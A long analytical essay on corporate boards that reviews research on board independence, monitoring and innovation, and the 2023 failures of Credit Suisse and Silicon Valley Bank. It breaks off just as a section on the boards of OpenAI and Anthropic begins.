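Executives with full-time jobs are more willing to join a board near home, so independent directors are easier to find in some places than in others. *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis, 2012) counted the non-financial companies within sixty miles of each company's headquarters, excluding direct competitors. Among small and medium-sized companies, those with more neighbours had boards that were more independent. The largest companies did not depend on the local supply, presumably because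 executives will travel further for a prestigious seat.

The researchers used this supply as an instrument for independence and found that independence improved performance. Raising the share of independent directors by 17 percentage points increased return on assets by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points (the median was 14%) and the ratio of market value to book value by about 0.16 (the median was 1.66). Simple comparisons of the same companies showed little or no effect.

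This design assumes that having many companies nearby affects a company's performance only through its board. A company in a busy region may also find skilled workers, customers and suppliers more easily. Knyazeva and colleagues argue that most companies chose their location long before they chose their current directors, and for unrelated reasons. They also adjusted for education, population density and industry clusters, and left out large cities and several industrial states. But most of these checks confirm that the supply of directors predicts board independence, without ruling out that it affects profits in other ways.

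The positive result may also apply only to companies that wanted more outside directors but couldn't find them. Companies that kept outsiders off their boards until the law changed could easily respond differently.

Knyazeva and colleagues excluded financial companies and did not study risk directly. They found that boards that were more independent paid chief executives a larger share of their compensation in stock options, which can encourage risk-taking because options gain value when the share price becomes more volatile. These boards were also quicker to replace chief executives. Both practices serve shareholders by making managers less comfortable, but at a bank they might weaken the caution that protects creditors.

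### Sudden deaths

Sudden deaths are unplanned, so investors' reaction to a director's sudden death is some guide to what the director was worth to them. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, examined such deaths in the United States from 1994 to 2007. According to a summary by the university HKUST (2011), 108 of the 229 directors who died were independent. When an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average, equivalent to a loss of about $35 million for a company of average size.

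The details suggest that independence itself mattered. The price fell less if the current chief executive had appointed the director or if the director had served for a long time. It fell more if the board had few outsiders, or if the director held the deciding vote, chaired the board or sat on the audit committee. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), an earlier draft with a slightly larger sample, found no significant price reaction to the deaths of insiders or of outside directors with ties to the company.

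The method works only if investors can judge a director's value correctly within days. It also measures the temporary loss of one director, because most companies appoint another independent director within a year. Knyazeva and colleagues criticize the design for this and for its small sample. Part of the fall in share price may reflect the loss of the director's skills, although Nguyen and Nielsen used directors who sat on several boards to separate skill from independence.

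*Powerful Independent Directors* finds that share prices fall significantly after an independent director dies only if the director was well connected. Amin and colleagues (2024) found that banks took less risk after a well-connected independent director died. Together, the two results suggest that such directors make a company more valuable to its shareholders and, if it is a bank, riskier. Both can be true if part of the shareholders' gain comes at the expense of creditors or a deposit insurer. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two studies cover different companies.

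Even solid evidence that independent directors increase a company's value would not establish that they reduce its chance of failure. When a manufacturer with little debt becomes more valuable, it has probably become better at its business. A bank's shares, however, can also rise because the bank has borrowed more against a government guarantee. This ambiguity affects every study that measures value.

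### Board reforms in other countries

Many countries besides the United States reformed boards. *Board reforms and firm value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2017) used difference-in-differences to study reforms in 41 countries and found that they raised companies' market value. The gains came from reforms that made boards and audit committees more independent. Separating the posts of chairman and chief executive did not add value.

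Reforms raised company value more when they let companies explain why they hadn't complied than when they made compliance compulsory. This may reflect that outside directors suit some companies better than others, since flexible rules let a company that would suffer from more outsiders keep its existing board. A simpler explanation could also be that countries that prefer flexible rules differ in other ways from those that prefer compulsory ones.

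The comparison assumes that companies in countries with reforms would otherwise have changed in the same way as companies elsewhere. But governments rarely choose the date of a reform at random. If they act after a scandal, share prices may recover once the scandal passes, even without the reform. If they reform boards together with accounting or investor protection, those other changes may explain some of the gain.

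### Bank executives who had to retire

In *Executive board composition and bank risk taking*, Berger, Kick and Schaeck (2012) measured bank risk directly, using data on 3,525 German banks from 1994 to 2010. A bank may replace its executives because it wants a new strategy, so they considered only changes that followed an executive's mandatory retirement. They compared each of these banks with similar banks that had no such change.

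The two measures of risk were risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets and the concentration of the bank's loans. Risk rose when the retirement made the executive team younger or increased its proportion of women. It fell when the proportion of executives with doctorates rose.

Mandatory retirement fixes when an executive leaves, but the bank still chooses the successor. A bank that plans to lend more cautiously might look for a successor with a doctorate, and the study's design cannot fully rule this out. Berger and colleagues also note that age and gender are closely related to work experience. Some of the apparent effect of younger or female executives may therefore come from experience, which the study does not measure.

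These executives sit on the management board rather than the supervisory board, so the study is evidence that the people who run a bank affect its risks, but not direct evidence about independent directors. Together with the research on the chairmen of Spanish savings banks, it suggests that a reform aimed only at outside directors may miss some of the people with the most influence on a bank's risks.

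### How much of the bank evidence would survive

By the standard of these designs, a convincing bank study needs to examine a board change that the bank did not choose and to measure risk. Most of the evidence on banks in 2008 fails the first condition. Beltratti and Stulz, like Erkens and colleagues, compared banks that already had different boards, so a bank's business could have shaped both its board and its losses. Minton and colleagues urge caution in interpreting their own results as causal. The same caution applies to Faleye and Krishnan's finding, which they cite, that banks with more independent boards lent less to high-risk borrowers.

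Studies that follow each bank over time provide somewhat better evidence. Vallascas and colleagues found that more independent boards were associated with lower risk after 2009, but only at banks that governments had rescued. Those banks had just been through the worst years in their history, and regulators were pressing them both to change their boards and to reduce their risks, so their risk might have fallen even if the old directors had stayed.

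Several bank studies use instruments, with mixed success. Some of these instruments are the average governance of other banks, the reorganization of risk departments at similar banks and the share of political appointees in Germany. All three could be related to a bank's risk for reasons other than its own board. Gilani and colleagues used the local supply of directors, which has the same strengths and weaknesses for banks as for other companies. They measured capital rather than total risk.

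The study by Amin and colleagues meets the standard best because it uses both directors' deaths and measures of bank risk. But it is about how well connected independent directors are, so it cannot show what would happen if a bank replaced insiders with outsiders.

Some of the evidence on incentives is stronger than the evidence on board composition because it comes from changes imposed on banks from outside. Congress tightened the rules for American thrifts in 1989, and German state banks learned in 2001 that they would lose their guarantees. After these changes, banks with different incentives behaved differently. Neither change altered who sat on the boards, so these studies support the claim that guarantees and ownership affect risk, but they don't show how much independent directors can reduce it.

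The weakness of the other studies counts against the claim that independence had no effect on risk, as well as the claim that independent or shareholder-friendly boards made banks riskier. As the mining example shows, independent directors can reduce risk even where the companies that have them are the most dangerous. The lack of any link between independence and risk at many large banks could therefore hide a protective effect, or a harmful one if cautious banks were the first to recruit outsiders.

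The American rules would provide a better test if researchers studied their effect on banks. Bank boards became much more independent between 2001 and 2003, so the rules probably forced some of them to change. But the test would mostly concern boards that moved from a minority of independent directors to a majority. By 2008, independent directors held almost 80% of the board seats at the institutions that Minton and colleagues studied. Duchin and colleagues point out that ten more percentage points may matter much less on a board that independent directors already control.

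## Board monitoring and corporate innovation

Researchers have also used the American rules of 2002 and 2003 to study another kind of risk, the chance that a company will spend money on a new idea that doesn't work. Shareholders bear most of that loss, so the conflict between shareholders and creditors matters less here than in banking. The main question is whether close monitoring by directors makes managers less willing to try something new.

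Exploration means entering new fields, while exploitation means improving what a company already knows how to do. A drug company explores when it tries an untested kind of treatment, and exploits its knowledge when it turns an existing injection into a tablet. Exploration usually fails but occasionally produces a breakthrough, whereas exploitation brings smaller, more reliable gains.

Patents provide a public record of both exploration and exploitation. Patent offices sort them by field of technology, so researchers can see whether a company has patented in a field before and how many other companies work there. Researchers also count how often later patents cite each one, as a rough guide to its influence. Exploration should produce more patents that are never cited and more that are cited very often, while exploitation should mostly add patents in between.

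### Why a chief executive might tell the board less

Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, especially about untried ventures. Adams and Ferreira (2005) explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* why this dependence may leave a tougher board knowing less than a friendly one.

In their model, a company must choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth investigating, and the directors can identify the best project only if they know this too. The chief executive would prefer a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in control. The decision has three stages:

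1. The chief executive decides whether to tell the directors which projects are worth investigating.
2. The directors decide how hard to monitor, which here means trying to take over the choice of project. Overruling a chief executive is unpleasant, but less so for independent directors, so an independent board tries harder.
3. If the directors gain control, they choose the project. Otherwise they give advice and the chief executive chooses.

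Directors who know more can do more good by taking control, so they also monitor harder. A chief executive who shares information therefore gets better advice but is more likely to lose control. Sharing is worthwhile if

*V* − *s* ≥ *I* × *s* × (*b* − *s*)

Here *V* is the uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, *s* is the uncertainty that remains after an informed board gives advice, *b* is the value the chief executive places on control, and *I* is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right, *I* × *s* is the increase in the chance of losing control. Losing control leaves the chief executive worse off by *b* − *s* rather than *b*, because an informed board removes the remaining uncertainty. A chief executive who values control enough stops sharing information once the board's independence exceeds a certain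 level.

A numerical example shows why shareholders might prefer a friendlier board. Suppose the chief executive values good advice at 4 and keeping control at 30, and must share information with the board to get that advice. Sharing it with a very independent board raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 30%, an expected loss of 6, so the chief executive withholds it. With a board half as independent, the chance rises from 5% to 15%, an expected loss of 3, so the chief executive shares it.

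Suppose also that the project is worth 100 to shareholders if an informed board chooses it, 90 if the chief executive chooses it with good advice, and 70 if the board knows nothing. With the friendlier board, shareholders get 91.5 on average. With the independent board, they would get 93 if the chief executive talked to it, but the chief executive does not, so they get 70.

Shareholders do not always want a friendly board. A chief executive who cares little about control will share information even with a fully independent one. If the chief executive cares a great deal about control, shareholders may still prefer a fully independent board, even though it will be told less, but only if its directors have a fair chance of finding things out for themselves. This fits Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors did worse at companies that were hard to learn about, though the directors'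 lack of information could explain that result on its own.

Adams and Ferreira also argue that the problem disappears when separate boards advise and monitor, as in a two-board system. This assumes that the advisers don't tell the monitors what they hear.

### Chief executives who can ask AI instead

Artificial intelligence gives chief executives private, almost free advice. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2025) model how this changes what chief executives tell their boards. The paper cites a large international survey in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025.

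In the model, a chief executive who cannot solve a problem can ask the board for help. The board gives good advice, but the request also reveals that the chief executive may not be very able, and a tough board will then find a replacement. Before AI, a chief executive in difficulty asks for help only if

π ≤ *q* × *w* ÷ *B*

where π is the chance that the board is tough, *q* is the chance that it solves the problem, *w* is the bonus for success and *B* is the value of keeping the job. If AI can solve the problem with probability *k*, the condition becomes

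π ≤ (*q* − *k*) × *w* ÷ *B*

The board's help now adds less, so the chief executive will accept less risk of dismissal to get it. Shareholders respond by choosing a less independent board. They also pay a smaller bonus, which further reduces the reward for asking for help. In Ferreira and Li's example, the board can solve 60% of problems and an AI can solve 20%. The best value of π for shareholders then falls from 50% to about 28%, or to about 23% if AI also lets the chief executive solve problems that are 50% harder.

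In the model, the chief executive still takes difficult problems to the board because the board gives better advice than the AI. Even so, the AI's availability leads shareholders to choose a friendlier board, which keeps some weak chief executives it should replace. The company loses value if AI mainly substitutes for the board's advice, but gains value if AI mainly makes the chief executive more capable.

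Giving the directors AI as well helps only partly. Independence would still decline unless AI improved the board's advice by considerably more than it improved as a substitute for that advice. Ferreira and Li also find that using AI to help directors discover problems for themselves makes no difference, but they assume that shareholders have already set pay and independence so that the chief executive discloses problems voluntarily. At a company where the chief executive is hiding something, directors who could find it themselves might make a large difference.

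These are predictions from theory. Ferreira and Li note that a test would have to separate the effects of chief executives' own use of AI from its effects on the rest of the company. The results also depend on directors giving better advice than AI. Once AI gives better advice, the chief executive in the model stops asking the board for advice, and a friendly board loses its main advantage.

### The costs of intense monitoring

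Outsiders rarely see what a chief executive tells the board, so researchers have to test these ideas indirectly. In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) examined how directors divide their time. Boards usually have three monitoring committees, one each to oversee the accounts, set executives' pay and nominate directors. Faleye and colleagues classified a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three.

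This is different from board independence, because two boards with the same number of independent directors can fall into different groups depending on how they assign committee seats.

The study covers large, medium-sized and small listed US companies between 1998 and 2006. An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (2009), which left out financial companies and utilities, gives the size of several effects:

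| Outcome | Difference at companies with intense monitoring |
|---|---|
| Chance that the chief executive leaves in a given year | 1.5 percentage points higher (average 12.2%) |
| Chief executive's pay beyond what the company's size, results and risk predict | 4.6 percentage points lower |
| Share-price reaction when the company announces an acquisition | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Company value, where the company needs little advice | 2.0 percentage points lower |
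| Company value, where the company needs much advice | 12.2 percentage points lower |

The figure for departures includes retirements, so it is weak evidence about dismissals by itself. Departures in bad years are better evidence. When a company's share return was one standard deviation below average, the chance that its chief executive left rose by 3.3 percentage points if its board monitored intensely and by 1.2 points otherwise. Companies with intensely monitoring boards also manipulated their reported profits less, so by the usual standards these boards monitored well.

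Faleye and colleagues found that companies with these boards made worse acquisitions, spent less on research and development, and obtained lower-quality patents. Innovation declined more at companies that needed more advice.

Faleye and colleagues suggest that chief executives take on risky research only if they expect the board to tolerate expensive mistakes, and otherwise choose routine projects with fairly safe results. A simpler explanation in the 2009 draft is that directors with too much committee work have no time left to give advice. Some of the draft's results support this. The loss of value was smaller at companies with larger boards, and companies were worth more if some experienced independent directors sat on none of the three committees.

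Adding directors could solve a shortage of time, but it would do little to reassure a chief executive who is afraid of the board. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* also raises the possibility that directors who spend more time on fully independent committees have fewer opportunities to question managers. If so, intense monitoring could weaken oversight as well as advice.

Intense monitoring by boards grew partly because stock exchange rules gave independent directors more of the committee work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, 48% of S&P 1500 companies had boards that monitored intensely in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. But companies still had some choice over who sat on which committee. A company whose products were failing might cut research and also ask its directors to watch the managers more closely.

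Research on friendlier directors has a similar weakness. *The bright side of co-opted boards* examines co-opted directors, who joined the board after the chief executive took office. At a typical company, each additional co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, and this association came mainly from co-opted directors who were formally independent. This is consistent with the idea that chief executives confide in friendly directors, even those who meet the legal definition of independence. But successful chief executives also tend to stay longer, so more directors join during their tenure, which would produce the same pattern.

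### More patents in familiar fields

In *Independent boards and innovation*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) used changes in regulation to study companies that moved to independent boards. This approach handles the selection problem better than that of Faleye and colleagues, although the companies that had to change were still unusual.

After the change, companies obtained more patents, made more claims in them (a claim defines what a patent protects) and received more citations in total. They also concentrated on fields they already knew and that were crowded with other companies. Most of the extra citations went to patents in the middle of the citation range. The numbers of uncited and very highly cited patents changed little.

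Total citations can rise without any more breakthroughs. Suppose a company obtains 100 patents a year. Nobody cites 20 of them, 75 receive 10 citations each, and 5 breakthroughs receive 200 each, for a total of 1,750 citations. After its board changes, the company obtains 20 more patents a year, each with 10 citations. Patents rise by 20% and citations by 11%, to 1,950, but there are still 5 breakthroughs, and their share of all patents has fallen from 5% to about 4%.

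The results therefore show more exploitation but not clearly less exploration. If companies had largely stopped exploring, both failures and breakthroughs should have become rarer. Companies may have continued their riskier research and added safer work. Independent directors can count new patents more easily than they can judge an untried idea, which might explain why the additional effort went into familiar fields.

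Other studies also find more innovation after reforms. Gu and Zhang (2017) report that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased both patents and citations per patent. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) compared companies across 40 countries and found that they spent more on research and development after governance reforms, especially reforms that required independent boards and audit committees. The effect was largest in high technology and health.

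These increases are hard to reconcile with the lower research spending that Faleye and colleagues found, but the studies measure different things. A company can appoint a majority of independent directors without putting most of them on two monitoring committees. An independent majority might encourage research while heavy committee work discourages it. Selection could also explain the disagreement. Neither research spending nor average citations can show whether a company explored more, because both can rise when it works harder to improve existing products.

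Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. Companies keep many inventions secret, and software firms protect their work differently from drug firms. A new board might also encourage managers to patent inventions they would previously have kept secret, which would raise the number of patents without any change in research.

A company that moves into a crowded field may gain citations even if its inventions are no better, because more later patents exist to cite them. Citations also take years to accumulate, so a recent breakthrough can look ordinary. The number of uncited patents is a poor measure of failure, because many failed projects never produce a patent.

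These objections apply less to the evidence that companies moved towards familiar fields, because it depends on which fields they patented in rather than how many citations their patents received. The apparent shift could still partly reflect a change in which inventions they chose to patent.

### Exploration and rare disasters

A board that discourages exploration reduces the risk of wasting research money, but not necessarily the risk of a rare disaster that harms people outside the company, because that danger may come from the established business.

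Suppose a chemical company has ten research projects, most of which will fail and cost only their budgets. It also has a profitable plant with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an explosion that would kill people nearby. The board cancels the research and spends the money on a second plant of the same design. The company's profits become steadier and its patents more predictable, but the annual chance of an explosion roughly doubles. Researchers who measured risk by research spending or the stability of profits would conclude that the company had become more cautious.

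The Spanish savings banks made a similar mistake when they expanded their lending to builders, a familiar business whose earnings were stable until the crash. Exploration can also make a company safer, for example when its engineers look for a process that cannot explode, but a board that favours quick and reliable results may cancel that work as readily as any other uncertain project.

In some companies the new projects are the dangerous ones, and a board that stops them protects the public. But if the danger grows with the scale or speed of existing work, moving effort from exploration to exploitation could increase it. Neither patents nor research budgets measure whether the danger comes from new projects or existing work.

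Adams and Ferreira model the choice of projects, but their reasoning may also apply to warnings. A chief executive who learns of a fault in a plant can tell the directors and get their help, but they may then close the plant or look for a new chief executive. Directors who would act most firmly on the warning may therefore be the least likely to hear it, unless they have another source, such as a risk officer who reports directly to them.

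## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank after the board reforms

After the 2008 crisis, governments in Europe and the United States set new rules for bank boards and executive pay. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank operated under such rules, and both failed in March 2023. Becht and colleagues argue that the reforms made failures like these more likely, because they tied managers more closely to shareholders and so encouraged risk-shifting. Both cases offer some evidence for this argument, but poor judgement and weak controls explain much of both failures.

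### The reforms after 2008

In 2009 David Walker, a former Bank of England director, reviewed bank governance for the British government. He blamed groupthink among directors and shareholders' lack of involvement. The review's 39 recommendations included closer contact between boards and large investors, and pay that reflected long-term shareholder value.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required larger banks to have risk committees and gave shareholders of all listed companies an advisory vote on executives' pay. It also required the board committees that set pay to consist entirely of independent directors. Section 956 of the act required regulators to ban pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions, but by January 2026 they had not agreed on a rule.

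A 2013 European Union directive required large banks to have risk committees of non-executive directors, strengthened checks on directors' fitness, and limited how many board seats each director could hold. It also capped bonuses at the level of fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed, and a later revision required at least half of each bonus to be paid in shares or similar instruments. In 2012, an expert group led by Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank, had recognized that shareholders have an incentive to take risks. The group recommended paying part of bonuses in bonds that lose value when a bank gets into trouble, but the EU did not adopt the idea.

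Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own fitness test for bank directors. After a 2013 referendum, it also gave shareholders a binding vote on executives' pay, a stricter rule than most countries had.

### Scandals and changes of strategy at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse got through 2008 without government support. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss regulator FINMA, describes what went wrong afterwards.

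| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | US authorities fine the bank $2.6 billion for helping American clients avoid tax |
| 2018 | FINMA finds serious gaps in its controls against money laundering |
| 2019 | News breaks that the bank had spied on its own senior executives |
| March 2021 | The bank closes four funds linked to the finance company Greensill, in which clients have $10 billion |
| March 2021 | The collapse of the hedge fund Archegos costs the bank about $5 billion |
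| Late 2022 | After rumours on social media, clients withdraw CHF 138 billion of about CHF 370 billion in deposits |
| March 2023 | UBS agrees to buy the bank, with state support |

Throughout this period, the board's stated strategy was to take less risk. In 2013 the bank planned to reduce its investment bank to half of its risk-weighted assets, and in 2020 it set a limit of one third. Each attempt was incomplete, and earnings remained volatile. FINMA also found that the bank's appetite for risk was too high for its controls.

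Some of Credit Suisse's directors knew little about banking. Hau, Radach and Thum quote the Swiss journalist Dirk Schütz on the board appointments of 2015, which included the head of the drug company Roche as vice-chairman and an expert on self-driving cars. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, approved all of the appointments.

From 2020 to 2022, Credit Suisse changed both its chairman and its chief executive twice. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of its executive board were new. Andreas Gottschling, the chairman of the board's risk committee, stepped down hours before the 2021 annual meeting because large shareholders were going to vote against him. The bank had no replacement ready, so the head of the audit committee led both committees.

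### Pay, dividends and new capital

Over its last ten financial years, Credit Suisse lost a total of CHF 2.1 billion and awarded its staff more than CHF 33 billion in variable pay. FINMA found that misconduct and excessive risks had little effect on bonuses, which the bank set mainly by looking at its competitors.

Becht and colleagues focus on how the board responded to shareholders' complaints. In 2017, 40% of votes went against the bank's pay report. The board then replaced the capital ratios in the targets for executives' long-term bonuses with measures of profitability such as return on equity. The chief executive also had to hold at least 500,000 shares, up from 350,000. Opposition fell to 14% the following year. The new targets are the paper's best evidence, because they resulted directly from shareholders' pressure and gave executives less reason to protect creditors.

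Total pay is harder to reconcile with their account. If a bank pays its employees billions while its shareholders lose money, the obvious conflict is between managers and shareholders, the conflict the reformers had tried to fix. FINMA says shareholders made little use of their power over pay, while Becht and colleagues say they used it actively. Shareholders often protested in large numbers, but they approved the pay report every year.

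The bank's payouts to shareholders seem to support the charge of risk-shifting. It made losses in 2015, 2016 and 2017 but declared dividends of about CHF 3.5 billion for those years. It also announced a share buyback in October 2020, months after FINMA had pressed it to suspend an earlier one.

But shareholders also put almost CHF 16 billion of new capital into Credit Suisse between 2015 and 2022, while FINMA's figures show about CHF 7 billion in dividends and buybacks. If reluctance to issue new shares is a sign of risk-shifting, the bank's shareholders shifted less risk than the dividends alone suggest.

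### What the regulator could and could not do

FINMA intervened often at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 problems for the bank to fix, 113 of which it rated high-risk or critical. From 2012 it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. After the Archegos loss it restricted the bank's growth in risky business and demanded a review of how much risk the bank was willing to take.

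These measures did not fix the underlying weaknesses. FINMA could not impose fines or choose the bank's strategy, and it says it had no firm legal basis for forcing the bank to cut bonuses. It had about 40 full-time positions for supervising Credit Suisse and UBS together. FINMA has an interest in blaming its limited powers, since it is asking for stronger ones, but the number of interventions is strong evidence that it had noticed the problems.

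Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout. In mid-2022 its common equity Tier 1 capital was 13.5% of risk-weighted assets, below the bank's own target of 14% but above the legal minimum. The group's parent company was more weakly capitalized, partly because a 2013 rule required FINMA to grant it relief.

The capital did not stop clients from leaving. By the end of March 2023, Credit Suisse had received CHF 168 billion in emergency loans from the Swiss central bank. The authorities wrote off about CHF 16.5 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis, even though shareholders received something from the sale to UBS.

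### Interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly by taking deposits too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and invested much of the money in long-term securities when interest rates were very low. Rates rose sharply in 2022.

A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year falls in value from 100 to about 80 if investors start to demand 4%. A bank that holds the bond to maturity still gets its 100 back, but it may have to sell at a loss if depositors want their money sooner. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was seeking new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's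 deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Banks measure this danger with the economic value of equity:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of deposits and other debts

Higher interest rates reduce both present values. Each falls by roughly its size times its duration times the rise in rates, where duration is the average time until the money is due. Nobody knows exactly when depositors will withdraw, so the bank has to assume a duration for its deposits.

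Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of five years, and deposits of 92. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, the assets lose about 10 in value. If the deposits are assumed to have a duration of one year, their value falls by only 1.8, which wipes out the bank's equity of 8. If the assumed duration is four years, their value falls by 7.4 and the bank still seems to have equity of more than 5, although its actual position is the same.

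The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of deposits, without reducing the risk. It also removed hedges against rising rates. After repeatedly failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it switched to easier assumptions in those tests too.

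### What the board knew

Silicon Valley Bank's board had approved measures of interest-rate risk that did not show the danger clearly. According to the Federal Reserve, managers did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and their updates did not properly highlight its liquidity problems until November 2022. The directors did not press for more information, and one told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth.

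In May 2022 supervisors sent Silicon Valley Bank a letter criticizing its board for not challenging managers enough about the risk information it received. The board's risk committee had also never met the chief risk officer without other managers present. The state regulator later published the letter (California DFPI, 2023).

Becht and colleagues note that none of the committee's seven members had held a senior job in risk management. Clifford Rossi, a finance professor and former risk manager quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), said directors need to be able to challenge managers' decisions effectively.

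The chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, left the post in April 2022, and the bank did not announce a successor until January 2023. The committee was responsible for filling the vacancy, according to Fortune (2023). It more than doubled its meetings to 18, Legal Dive reports. Frequent meetings raised a bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk officers' standing, but this committee probably met more often because the bank was already in trouble. The vacancy cannot be the main cause of the failure, because the bank began exceeding its limits five years earlier, but it left the bank without a senior executive responsible for risk in the year when interest rates rose fastest.

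The Federal Reserve was also slow to act. It rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although examiners repeatedly noted weak risk management. An internal Federal Reserve report recorded a breach of the bank's interest-rate limits in late 2021, but supervisors issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank fix them.

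The Federal Reserve partly blames Silicon Valley Bank's failure on its own decision to loosen its rules and supervision after Congress passed a deregulation law in 2018. The Virginia Bankers Association, an industry group, correctly replies that the law still required a bank of this size to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. But a bank can meet the committee requirement without appointing anyone who understands the risks.

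### Loyal to shareholders or bad at the job?

Becht and colleagues argue that the Credit Suisse board served its shareholders "all too effectively". In their view, shareholders punished directors after the Archegos loss because they were angry that the risks had failed, not because they objected to risk-taking itself. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because shareholders' approval of a risky bank and their votes against its directors both count as support for it.

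Becht and colleagues also describe the withdrawals from Credit Suisse as a "competence run", in which clients lost faith in the managers even though the bank had enough capital. This fits the incompetence explanation at least as well as their own, because spying on executives and failing to control money laundering did not give shareholders a gamble worth taking. The Swiss parliament's inquiry also blamed years of mismanagement by the board and executives, according to SwissCommunity's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*. Hau and colleagues treat the bank as an example of what happens when directors lack expertise, in line with their findings on German banks. But one bank is weak evidence for that claim, especially since US banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before 2008.

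The evidence for misplaced incentives is stronger at Silicon Valley Bank. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. In 2022, 89% of shareholder votes supported this pay plan. The Federal Reserve concluded that the board had put short-term profits ahead of managing risk. Removing the hedges protected profits but exposed the bank to a larger loss.

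But a board that does not understand a risk cannot deliberately shift it to creditors. Most of the bank's deposits were also uninsured, so depositors had good reason to watch the bank closely and leave early, but they apparently did not see the danger either. Most plausibly, pay encouraged managers to ignore the risk and the board knew too little to stop them.

### Putting creditors' representatives on the board

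Becht and colleagues propose letting deposit insurers nominate bank directors or, preferably, appoint and remove them without a shareholder vote. Shareholders currently nominate, elect and remove directors, so even directors who pass every fitness test depend on shareholders' support. A deposit insurer pays when a bank fails but gains nothing when the bank's gambles succeed. Insurers also have staff who understand banks, at least in countries such as the United States.

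Their model is the French aerospace company Safran. The state owns about 11% of the shares but appoints some directors directly and can veto certain major decisions, because it bears risks to national defence that go well beyond its investment. To avoid the problems of Germany's state banks, they would keep politicians out of the selection and give the seats to qualified people who represent the insurer.

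They also propose paying executives partly in bonds that lose their value if the bank gets into serious trouble. Credit Suisse had already used such awards. A reform that took effect in 2022 capped these awards and cash at a combined CHF 2 million per executive and required at least 70% of variable pay to be in shares. The bank therefore moved away from paying executives like creditors shortly before it failed, but the earlier awards had not prevented its worst losses.

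Becht and colleagues give less support to two further options. Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra have suggested making executives, directors and other insiders personally liable for more of a failed bank's losses, which would require major changes to company law. The state could also buy shares with extra voting rights, but politicians might then direct the bank's lending.

Directors appointed by an insurer would have a clear reason to object when a bank removes its hedges or pays dividends after a loss. They would still depend on managers for information, as Silicon Valley Bank's directors did. They might also be too cautious, because they would not be rewarded for loans that turn out well. A bank that could never fail would have to refuse many loans worth making, although Becht and colleagues say the best probability of failure for a systemically important bank is zero. Giving insurers only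 a minority of the seats would reduce the risk of excessive caution. Neither bank had such directors, so the failures show at most that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

### More capital instead

Anat Admati, Martin Hellwig and Richard Portes examined the American bank failures of 2023 and similarly concluded that banks took excessive risks while others bore the losses. They recommend stricter supervision and much more capital, which would reduce shareholders' incentive to gamble regardless of who sits on the board.

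Becht and colleagues object that this relies on regulators to set the right level, resist lobbying and act quickly, which they have repeatedly failed to do. They add that Credit Suisse collapsed with adequate capital. The first objection is serious, but it also applies to their own proposal, since the insurer would be a public agency too. The second is weaker, because the collapse of a bank that met the existing minimum doesn't show what would happen under a much higher one. The Swiss government takes a middle position. It considers capital and liquidity requirements decisive but not sufficient, because banks must also take responsibility for their strategy and culture.

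### The banks that did not fail

Most large banks had adopted the reforms by 2023, so almost any large bank that failed would have had a risk committee and mostly independent directors. If the reforms had cut a large bank's chance of failing in a given year from 2% to 1%, about 10 of every 100 such banks would fail over a decade instead of about 18. Someone who studied only those 10 would find that all of them had followed the rules, and might conclude that the rules were useless or harmful.

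Becht and colleagues accept that supervisors have sometimes used the new rules to block unsuitable directors or make bonuses depend on risk, but they regard these successes as rare. Bank failures alone cannot show how rare they are, because banks that avoid disaster are seldom investigated.

UBS had the same regulator as Credit Suisse and the same binding votes on pay. It needed a government rescue in 2008, when Credit Suisse did not, but in 2023 it bought Credit Suisse. Rules that applied to both banks cannot on their own explain why only one of them failed.

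## The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something close to what Becht and colleagues propose for banks. At each company, a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors, and those directors have duties to people other than shareholders. Both arrangements are new, and outsiders learn little about what the directors discuss.

### A board with no duty to investors

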